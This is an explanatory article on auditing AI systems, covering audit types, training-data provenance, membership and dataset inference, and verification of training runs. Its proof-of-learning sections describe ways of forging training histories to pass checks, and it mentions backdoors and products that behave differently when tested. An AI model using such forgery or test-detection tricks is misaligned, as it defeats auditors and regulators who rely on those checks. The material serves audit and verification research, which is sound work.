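# Auditing AI Systems from Training Data to Deployment, and Who Does the Checking

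## What an AI audit is and what makes a system auditable

An AI audit checks stated claims or requirements about an artificial intelligence (AI) system against evidence and ends in a reported conclusion. The claims can concern the system's data, how its developer trained it, how it behaves, or what an organisation does with it. Auditability is the degree to which the system and its records allow someone who did not build it to carry out such a check. Audits are needed because customers, regulators and the people a system scores or sorts mostly depend on the developer's own account. Publishing more information does not fully solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Other industries handle the same problem by letting an independent auditor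 read confidential records and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

The practice began with outsiders testing commercial products. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported bias against Black defendants. Later in the decade, academic researchers ran similar tests on commercial face-analysis software. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an audit that a company's own staff would carry out throughout development. That April, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to move from statements of principle to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. It also recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits.

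Much of AI auditing is still at the proposal stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on AI audits, found that over 66% of the audits in its sample were concepts or proposals. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and most had no independent external auditor.

### Audit, evaluation, assurance and certification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might run a thousand sample job applications through a hiring model and count which applicants it favours. The count becomes audit evidence once someone compares it with a requirement and reports the result.

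Assurance is a wider term, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, including developers' work on their own products. Certification is narrower. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) quotes an international standard that defines it as third-party attestation, in which an independent body issues a statement that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. That statement is not by itself a legal guarantee, according to a note in the *Attestation* glossary entry from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project. Accreditation concerns the competence of the bodies that test and certify.

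Writers use the word "audit" inconsistently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that standards for certification bodies use "audit" for examinations of a process and "evaluation" for examinations of a product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) does nearly the reverse, using "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that cover both technology and process. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, allows audits of management systems, processes, products and services. A buyer who sees "audit" on a report's cover therefore learns little about what was examined.

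The other common distinction concerns who does the checking:

- In a first-party audit, an organisation checks its own product. ISO/IEC puts an outside consultant in this category too, if the consultant acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control.
- In a second-party audit, the checker has a user's interest in the product. An employer that examines a hiring tool before buying it is an example.
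- In a third-party audit, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

Some checks are hard to classify. ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent users, which makes their checks second-party, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Contractors paid by the company are a harder case. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that they may not count as external oversight, whatever the contract calls them. It also notes that work by journalists and academics falls outside the conventional meaning of an audit, although such work has exposed serious weaknesses. ProPublica's investigation is an audit only if the definition depends on what the checker did, regardless of who commissioned it.

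### What an audit needs

An audit needs a claim or criterion, evidence that bears on it, access to that evidence, and an auditor who is free to report the findings.

Most audit failures start with a claim that is too vague to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the invented example of a firm that uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to email documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email, but nobody can check this because the firm hasn't specified a policy, a period or any records. Zhao and colleagues narrow the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March. The revised claim is that each of these emails complied with version 3 of a named policy, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. An auditor can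 then compare the agent's log with those of the server that issues approvals and the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

An auditor can find the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is supported only if the auditor establishes that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. It is undecidable if a necessary record is missing. In the worked case, the agent sent one email after a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, with no approval on the server, which contradicted the claim. A second email remained undecidable because the firm had lost an hour of server logs while moving its storage.

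Auditors also need to check that the evidence is true. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a procedure where the company submits documents, the auditor forms a preliminary opinion on whether they satisfy the criteria, and the auditor then investigates whether the documents are true before reaching a final opinion. An audit that stops at the preliminary opinion shows only that the documents would satisfy the criteria if they were true. The strength of a record as evidence also depends on who wrote it. A log that a system keeps of its own actions is weaker evidence than one kept by a separate machine that the system cannot alter.

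Audits often stall over access to information. Assurance firms told the UK government that they could not learn enough about the systems they were meant to assess. Their clients may worry about revealing commercial secrets, or may not know how much an auditor needs and so fear sharing too much.

Freedom to report covers problems during the audit as well as the final verdict. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), since replaced by the 2026 edition, auditors should disclose significant obstacles they met and any disagreement with the company that they could not resolve. If a contract lets the company delete these disclosures, readers cannot tell whether an audit found no problems or was obstructed.

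*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A company that publishes almost nothing about its system but keeps complete records and opens them to an auditor has a more auditable system than a company that publishes a long, candid description but keeps no logs to check it against. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability by whether an auditor can obtain accurate and relevant material for concrete audit questions, so the same system can be auditable for one claim and not for another.

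### Lifecycle, records and access

Auditors want material created at different stages of a system's lifecycle, which runs from data collection through training, testing and deployment to later changes and retirement. During training, a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Logs are time-stamped records of events, such as which files a training run read or which version of a model answered a request. If nobody kept a log at the time, an auditor may be unable to recreate it later.

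Control of a model also passes between organisations over its lifecycle. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report, points out that the company deploying a model may train it further (fine-tuning) and so become a developer itself. Neither the original developer nor the deploying company then has the model's full history.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort an auditor's access into four kinds:

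- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access opens the weights and the model's internal activity, and allows fine-tuning.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including documents, code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

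Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure. Casper and colleagues treat these separately, which is more useful for planning an audit because an auditor can have all of a model's weights and still know almost nothing about how it was trained.

### Hashes and commitments

Auditors often need to know whether a file they receive is the same file that existed earlier or that runs elsewhere. They can check by comparing the files' hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file, and it changes if the file does. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters from a file of any size. For "hello" the characters begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Anyone who runs the function on an identical file gets identical characters, and nobody has published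 a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A commitment is a published hash that lets an auditor check later whether a file has changed, without making the file public. Suppose that on 1 March a developer writes its list of data sources into a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. The random number stops a competitor from discovering the list by hashing plausible guesses until one matches. In September an auditor receives the file in confidence and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the developer has not changed the list since March, because adding or deleting even one source would produce a different hash. If the file also contains a hash of each dataset, the auditor can check the datasets in the same way.

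A commitment does not make the content true. If a developer left a source off the list in March, the list it committed to is false.

### One hiring model and four claims

A company might sell employers a model that ranks job applicants. The employer uploads the applications, the model scores each one, and a recruiter reads the highest-scoring ones first. The company claims that it trained the model only on the data it lists, that it trained the model as its documentation describes, that the model treats groups of applicants alike, and that employers use the same version the company tested.

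| Claim | Where the evidence arises | What an auditor needs | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only listed data | Data collection, training | The list, the data files, and logs of what the training run read | Outside-the-box |
| Trained as documented | Training | Code, settings, logs and checkpoints | Outside-the-box, plus white-box for the checkpoints |
| Groups treated alike | Testing, deployment | A definition of "alike", test applications, and results from real use | Black-box at least |
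| Version in use is version tested | Testing, deployment, later changes | A hash of the tested model and records of which model scored each applicant | Outside-the-box |

The data claim is hard to verify because of the word "only". An auditor who queries the finished model might find signs that a particular document was in the training data, but no number of queries can show that nothing else was. Financial auditors call this the difference between occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether the records include every event), and Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. Evidence of completeness has to come from records made while the company gathered the data and trained the model.

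For the training claim, suppose the documentation states that the company never trained the model on any client's past hiring decisions. A model with that training and a model without it could give similar scores to every application in the auditor's sample. The code, the logs and the sequence of checkpoints might let the auditor tell the two apart. According to Casper and colleagues' table of techniques and the access each requires, checks of data and methods require outside-the-box access, and even full white-box access is not enough.

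The claim about groups is the best suited to testing, provided that somebody has first defined "alike". Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the job's requirements. A model that shortlists exactly those 80 people treats every qualified applicant the same. But it shortlists women at 60% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold for possible discrimination under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute also used different definitions, and each side's claim held under its own. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly labelled people in each racial group as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in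 every group.

A test can also reveal a problem without revealing its cause. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose AI system sets premiums. An auditor submits test applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. The auditor can trace the difference only after gaining access to the insurer's systems, where the cause turns out to be outdated data from a period when those areas had more young drivers and more accidents. Conversely, even perfect records of the hiring model's data and training would not show an auditor how it ranks people, so someone has to run the model.

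An employer can rely on the test result only as far as the version claim holds. The company could pass a fairness test in May and replace the model in June. It could also build a product that behaves differently when tested. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a precedent. To check the claim, an auditor would compare the hash of the tested weights with an identifier that the live system records each time it scores an applicant. Matching weights don't fully settle the claim, because the company can change the software that reads the applications, or an employer can move the cut-off score for an interview, without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for identifiers of these controls as well as of the model.

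## Checking what data a model was trained on

The hiring company's first claim was that it trained its model only on the data it lists. To check this, an auditor has to find out where the data came from, what the company did to it, and whether the list leaves anything out. Tests on the finished model can supplement the company's records, but they are much less reliable than early results suggested.

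### Records and dataset documentation

For the hiring model, an auditor would ask for records of:

- **Sources:** which client or website supplied each file.
- **Licences and consent:** the contract terms that allow training, and the privacy notice that applicants saw.
- **Collection dates:** when each application or web page entered the collection.
- **Filtering and labelling:** what the company removed and under which rule, who labelled the rest, and what instructions they had.
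- **Versions and deletions:** a hash of each version of the dataset, with a log of what the company later took out and why.

The filtering records are easy to overlook. If the company dropped every application with a gap in employment, it may have removed more women than men, and its list of sources would not show this.

NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) collects similar requests from auditors. One commenter, Audit AI, proposed that developers keep at least enough to retrain the model, including the dataset, the settings and the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run). NTIA recommends that developers keep documentation while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. Commenters suggested anywhere from three years to at least seven for that later period.

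Researchers have proposed standard formats for documenting datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who maintains it. Data cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, are shorter structured summaries for a wider range of readers. Both formats describe a dataset as a whole, so an auditor who wants to trace a single document needs a provenance record, which lists its original publisher and each later copy and change.

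In practice, this information is often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the origins and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning. On popular sites that host datasets, it found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A developer that copies the licence from a hosting site into its own datasheet can therefore record the wrong one in good faith, so the auditor has to check the dataset's original release.

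### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires some of this information to be public. Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. (A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.) Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The form is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires different amounts of detail for different kinds of data:

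| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images) | Names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content | Who the rights holders are, and which works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
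| Scraped websites | Names of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, kinds of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All other domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Which products it came from, and its type | Any further detail |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | The generated data itself |

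Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers report the total size of their data only as one of three broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Providers don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

The Commission set these limits because the Act asks for a summary and protects trade secrets. It recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can impose fines, but it does not check whether the provider used individual works.

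OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little an auditor may learn from a completed template. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, and it does not give the version. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI describes kinds of site instead, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". The template also has a yes-or-no question about licences from rights holders, to which OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content.

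Other large developers have been similarly vague. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Compliance improved after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of that study, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. Its best grades went mostly to smaller developers and public projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ for either transparency or usefulness. The lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The tracker's grades measure how clear and complete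 the summaries are. The graders had no access to the underlying data, so they could not check whether the summaries were true.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies that week how they comply with EU copyright rules, and contacted developers that had published no summary.

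### Sampling the stored data

An auditor with access to the stored training data, or corpus, can check the documentation against it. The developer first commits to the whole corpus by publishing one hash, computed from a list of every item's hash. The auditor then picks items at random, checks that their hashes are on the list, and traces each item to a listed source and a valid licence. The developer has to commit before the auditor picks the sample because a developer that knew the sample in advance could clean up those items first.

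The size of the sample determines what the auditor can conclude. If a fraction *f* of the corpus breaks the rules, the chance that a random sample of *n* items includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% of the items have no valid licence, a sample of 300 will include at least one with 95% probability. When only one item in a million has no valid licence, the auditor needs a sample of about three million for the same probability.

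Sampling therefore works for widespread problems but is nearly useless for finding one particular book. The auditor has to search the whole corpus for that. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) indexed the full training corpus of OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, and looked up short sequences from each candidate text. If the corpus were confidential, the auditor would need access to such an index or have to rely on the developer to run the search.

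Neither method can detect a dataset that the developer kept outside the committed corpus. To rule that out, the auditor also needs proof that the training run used only that corpus.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it was trained on. The simplest test averages the probabilities and flags the text if the average is above a threshold. This test needs grey-box access because the auditor has to see the probabilities.

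The simple test also flags predictable text that the model was not trained on, such as a standard legal notice. Researchers have tried several corrections. One, called Zlib, compares the model's score with how far a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a model should assign a higher probability to an unusual name or phrase if it was trained on the passage.

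Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% scored about 0.7 on a popular benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, where the unseen articles dated from after the model's training. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, suspected that the test was detecting the age of the articles. When they used seen and unseen Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then compared two sets that the model had not trained on, older Wikipedia text that the developers had held out and the newer articles, and the AUC was 0.7 again.

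Other benchmarks had the same flaw. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models' release. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the "seen" texts from the "unseen" ones without querying a model, because the two groups used different words.

Shi and colleagues built their benchmark to remove such differences by matching the vocabulary of seen and unseen texts and, where possible, their quality and dates. They also discarded unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. A word-counting classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Of the 18 membership tests they ran, the best averaged 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest, matched that average but scored only 0.59 on data from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It did better on data from the middle stage, largely because curated maths problems are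 easier to detect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

An AUC of 0.68 means that the test ranks about one in three pairs of seen and unseen texts wrongly, which is too weak to support a finding about a single document. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. Developers often train on each text only once, in an enormous corpus, so a single text may leave little trace. Seen and unseen texts also overlap, and it is unclear whether an article counts as unseen if the model was trained on long quotations from it. Better tests might help with the first problem, but the second depends partly on how "unseen" is defined.

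*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes a more fundamental objection. Before accusing a developer, an auditor needs to know how often the test flags texts that the model never saw. Measuring that requires unseen texts that are otherwise just like the suspect one, and auditors usually can't collect them after a model's release. A publisher can prepare by generating many random strings, putting one in its article and keeping the others secret. If the model later assigns the published string a far higher probability than the secret ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

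### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many texts. An author might suspect that a developer trained on all of their books, for example. In the procedure of Maini and colleagues, the author supplies published passages and comparable passages that nobody else has seen, such as unused drafts. An independent party then runs the test:

1. It divides each set of passages in two.
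2. It scores the first halves with 52 membership tests and fits a linear model that learns which tests best separate published passages from drafts.
3. It applies that linear model to the second halves.
4. It uses a statistical test to check whether the published passages look more familiar to the AI model than the drafts do.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had not used the books. Maini and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as a detection. They tested the method on models with up to 12 billion parameters (weights) trained on the Pile, a public dataset with 20 parts. It detected all 20 parts and gave no false positives when they compared two sets of unseen text. A thousand passages were enough in every case, and about a hundred for more than half of the parts.

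These results are much better than those for single texts, but the threshold of 0.1 is lenient. Even with perfectly matched passages, it would wrongly flag about one unused dataset in ten. An auditor who screens many datasets should set a stricter threshold.

The method also requires the two sets of text to match closely, the same requirement that undermined membership inference. Drafts differ from finished chapters, and few authors have kept a suitable comparison set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even a random selection of one author's blog posts differed measurably from the rest. It proposes generating artificial comparison texts in the author's style, then correcting for the differences the generator introduces. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns of false positives even when both sets come from one published benchmark,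 because its training and test portions can differ.

Some newer versions need less access to the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's written answers, but it is unreliable if the developer used fewer than half of the suspect texts. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its outputs change, because they change more if the model was already trained on that data. This method still needs a comparison set that the model was certainly never trained on.

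A positive result would be evidence that the hiring company's list is incomplete, but an auditor can test only for datasets that someone already suspects were used in training.

### Missing, synthetic and personal data

A provenance record may list a web address, but the page may have changed or disappeared since the crawler visited. Common Crawl keeps dated copies, but an auditor can use them only if the developer names the version, and the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers don't. If the developer has also deleted its own copy, the auditor has nothing to compare with the published hash, and any claim that depends on the missing data can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

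Synthetic data makes the chain of sources longer. OpenAI's summary lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". An auditor would need the training records of all of those models to trace that material fully. Searching the new model's corpus may not reveal the original source. If an earlier model was trained on a novel and produced a close paraphrase, the novel's own sentences won't appear in the new model's data. Most membership tests have a similar weakness because they respond to exact wording.

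Under EU data protection law, an outside auditor needs a lawful basis to read personal data in a training set. Job applications contain names and work histories, and some mention health or ethnic origin, which are subject to stricter rules. The applicants may not know that their applications could be audited. The developer could black out the personal details first, but the altered file would no longer match the original's hash. If the developer instead hashes each field of an application separately from the start, the auditor can still verify the fields that remain visible. The developer could also run the auditor's program on the full data and return only totals, but the auditor would then have to trust that the developer ran the unaltered program on the right files.

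## Checking how a model was trained

The hiring company's second claim was that it trained the model as its documentation describes and never used a client's past hiring decisions. A committed corpus cannot prove this, because it does not show that the weights the company sells came from training on that data alone. Repeating the training usually produces a different model, so an auditor cannot check the claim simply by retraining and comparing the results.

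### Why a trained model is hard to rebuild

Programmers can check ordinary software with a reproducible build. An independent party compiles the source code in the same build environment and compares the result's hash with that of the released program. If someone inserted malicious code during the original build, the hashes differ. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains why this check fails for trained models. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines normally produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

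Some of the variation is deliberate. A training program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data, and a developer can make both repeatable by recording the random seed. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and its scheduling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

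Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original in small image classifiers. They kept the starting weights and data order the same, then divided the distance between the original and the copy by the distance between two independently trained models. For a single step the ratio was about 0.001. For a whole run it was about 0.96 on the smaller of their two networks, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. A "deterministic" mode in PyTorch, a widely used training library, reduced that to 0.57 but did not help with the larger network. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that the mode's guarantee covers only one release of the library on one platform.

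Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking training differently from the rest of the pipeline. Preparing the data, converting the weights to another file format and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) can all be made to give identical outputs from identical inputs, so an auditor can repeat them and compare hashes. Only training would then depend on attestation, a signed statement that the developer followed a set procedure under controlled conditions. An auditor of the hiring company could re-run the program that cleaned the applications and confirm that the file employers use came from the final checkpoint.

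This leaves a small gap, but the company's claim is about that gap. Attestation also shifts trust to whoever signs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an intruder who controls a training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model would still carry a valid signature. Secure enclaves could tie the signature to the hardware, but they do not yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

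### Proof-of-learning

Although a whole run is not repeatable, a short stretch of it nearly is. Jia and colleagues built proof-of-learning on this fact. They wanted to help developers prove ownership of stolen models and check training that they had outsourced, but, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) notes, a regulator could use the same record. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records the settings, which data items each step used, and hashes of those items.
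2. The developer signs and timestamps the record, so that nobody can quietly change it later.
3. The verifier examines the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test checks whether they look like random draws of the declared kind. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The verifier chooses some segments, meaning the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps on the recorded data.
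5. The verifier accepts the segment if its result lies within a tolerance, δ, of the next saved checkpoint.

The tolerance has to be larger than the hardware noise and smaller than the distance between independently trained models. In the experiments, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough to keep the noise below that distance. Many developers already save checkpoints that often.

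To limit the computation, Jia and colleagues had the verifier re-run only the training segments in which the weights changed most. They reasoned that real training updates tend to be small, while a forger who had skipped the training would need a large jump somewhere.

### Forged training histories

Researchers soon found ways to forge these records. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) started with a finished model and invented checkpoints leading up to it, with gaps smaller than the verifier's tolerance. They then imperceptibly altered the training images until training on them barely moved the weights. A verifier who repeats the training between two checkpoints therefore ends up near the first, which is close enough to the second to pass. For one set of small images, forged histories of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed and took less time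 to make than the real training run of 78,000 steps.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included all the original proposal's authors, replied that this attack relied on generous settings. It failed on one of the datasets when they cut the checkpoint interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten. But they also found two attacks that needed less computation and did not require the forger to control those settings.

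In one attack, the forger places checkpoints along a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights and declares a learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights) of almost zero. The verifier's copy then hardly moves, whatever data is listed in the record. This forgery required no training and passed even when the verifier re-ran every segment. The other attack exploits the rule for choosing which segments to check. In each pass through the data, the forger does a few genuine updates, makes them unusually large, and invents the rest. A verifier who checks the five largest updates therefore finds only genuine ones.

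Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update, so that the difference between the recorded and repeated updates must be smaller than either update. This stopped every attack known at the time. An attack that uses a near-zero learning rate, for example, fails because the repeated update is almost zero and the recorded one differs from it too much. They could not prove that the rule would stop future attacks, because nobody has an exact model of hardware noise or knows whether someone with the final weights can always construct a plausible training history with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved.

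### Choosing segments at random

The attack on the largest updates works because the forger knows which segments the verifier will choose. The remedy, as with sampling a corpus, is for the developer to hand over the complete record before the auditor chooses segments at random. If a run has 10,000 segments and the developer forged 1% of them, the chance that 300 chosen at random include a forged one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the segments are equally long, checking those 300 takes about 3% of the original computing.

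If the developer forged only one segment, the chance of catching it falls to 300 in 10,000, or 3%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to re-run 9,500 segments, which takes nearly as much compute as training the model again. Both figures assume that re-running a forged segment always exposes it, but the attacks on the tolerance show that it may not.

### Proof-of-training-data

The forgers in these experiments had a stolen model and wanted to avoid the cost of training. A developer under audit has trained its own model, so it has a real training history to alter and may be willing to spend a lot to do so. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed proof-of-training-data for this case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the auditor its data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether the declared data produced the final weights.

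One defence is to derive the run's random seed from the training data before training starts. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later removes a document from the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the new data order no longer matches the checkpoints. The developer also can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when each item is used.

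The auditor then needs a cheap way to see whether the order fits. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. They measure this memorisation as

*M* = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the training text),

where loss is the model's prediction error. In an honest run, *M* for each segment's data is highest, on average, at the checkpoint saved immediately afterwards, and then fades. The auditor can look for this peak in every segment with a sample of 1% of the data. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computing cost of the run, not counting any segments that the auditor decides to re-run.

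They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and simulated four kinds of false record:

| False record | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Interpolation | Fills that jump with invented checkpoints | No memorisation peak at the invented checkpoints |
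| Addition | Trains on extra data that it does not declare | An unusually large change in the weights, which a re-run confirms |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many declared items that show little memorisation |

For the hiring company, the addition of undeclared data matters most. The memorisation test can't detect it because the auditor has no copy of that data. In the experiments, the change in the weights stood out when the researchers added a large amount to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so the method cannot yet find a copyrighted book or a planted backdoor. It might also miss a few thousand past hiring decisions.

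The method has two other large gaps. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own outputs, because the developer can't hash data that does not exist yet. It also requires the developer to show its data and weights to the auditor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describe zero-knowledge proofs of training, which are meant to avoid that disclosure.

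*PoTS* (2025) proposes checking a language model during training. An auditor tests how sensitive the model's output layer is to small changes in the input, which can reveal that a training step departed from the declared data or settings. Each check takes a third as long as a training step, and the auditor can flag a problem at the step where it occurs. The paper reports that the protocol makes backdoors much less effective even when up to 10% of the training data contains the trigger. It is unfair to Jia and colleagues in dismissing proof-of-learning as impractical because of full retraining, since their verifier re-runs only selected segments. The greater difficulty with *PoTS* is that a developer has to admit the auditor before training begins.

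### Exact replay

All these methods need a tolerance because the auditor's copy never matches exactly. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model whose training can be checked without one. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get the same result down to the last bit. The model has 1.6 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens.

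To achieve this, they fixed the order of every sum and made all types of chip follow the same rounding rules. They also computed each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, because different chips otherwise draw different numbers from the same seed. The order of the data does not depend on how many machines take part, so one computer can work through the shares of all 48 GPUs in turn. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can repeat a step and compare the resulting hash with the published one, as with ordinary software.

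*OPEN-1B* therefore shows that training can be reproduced, at least for a small model. But training was about five times slower than with a standard PyTorch version on the full cluster, and twelve times slower in a one-machine comparison at the same numerical precision. Gensyn could train on only a tenth of the data that a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, had used, and its model scored lower on most of the benchmarks. Gensyn also describes its library of reproducible operations as proprietary, so an auditor may have to check the run with a developer's tool that they cannot inspect.

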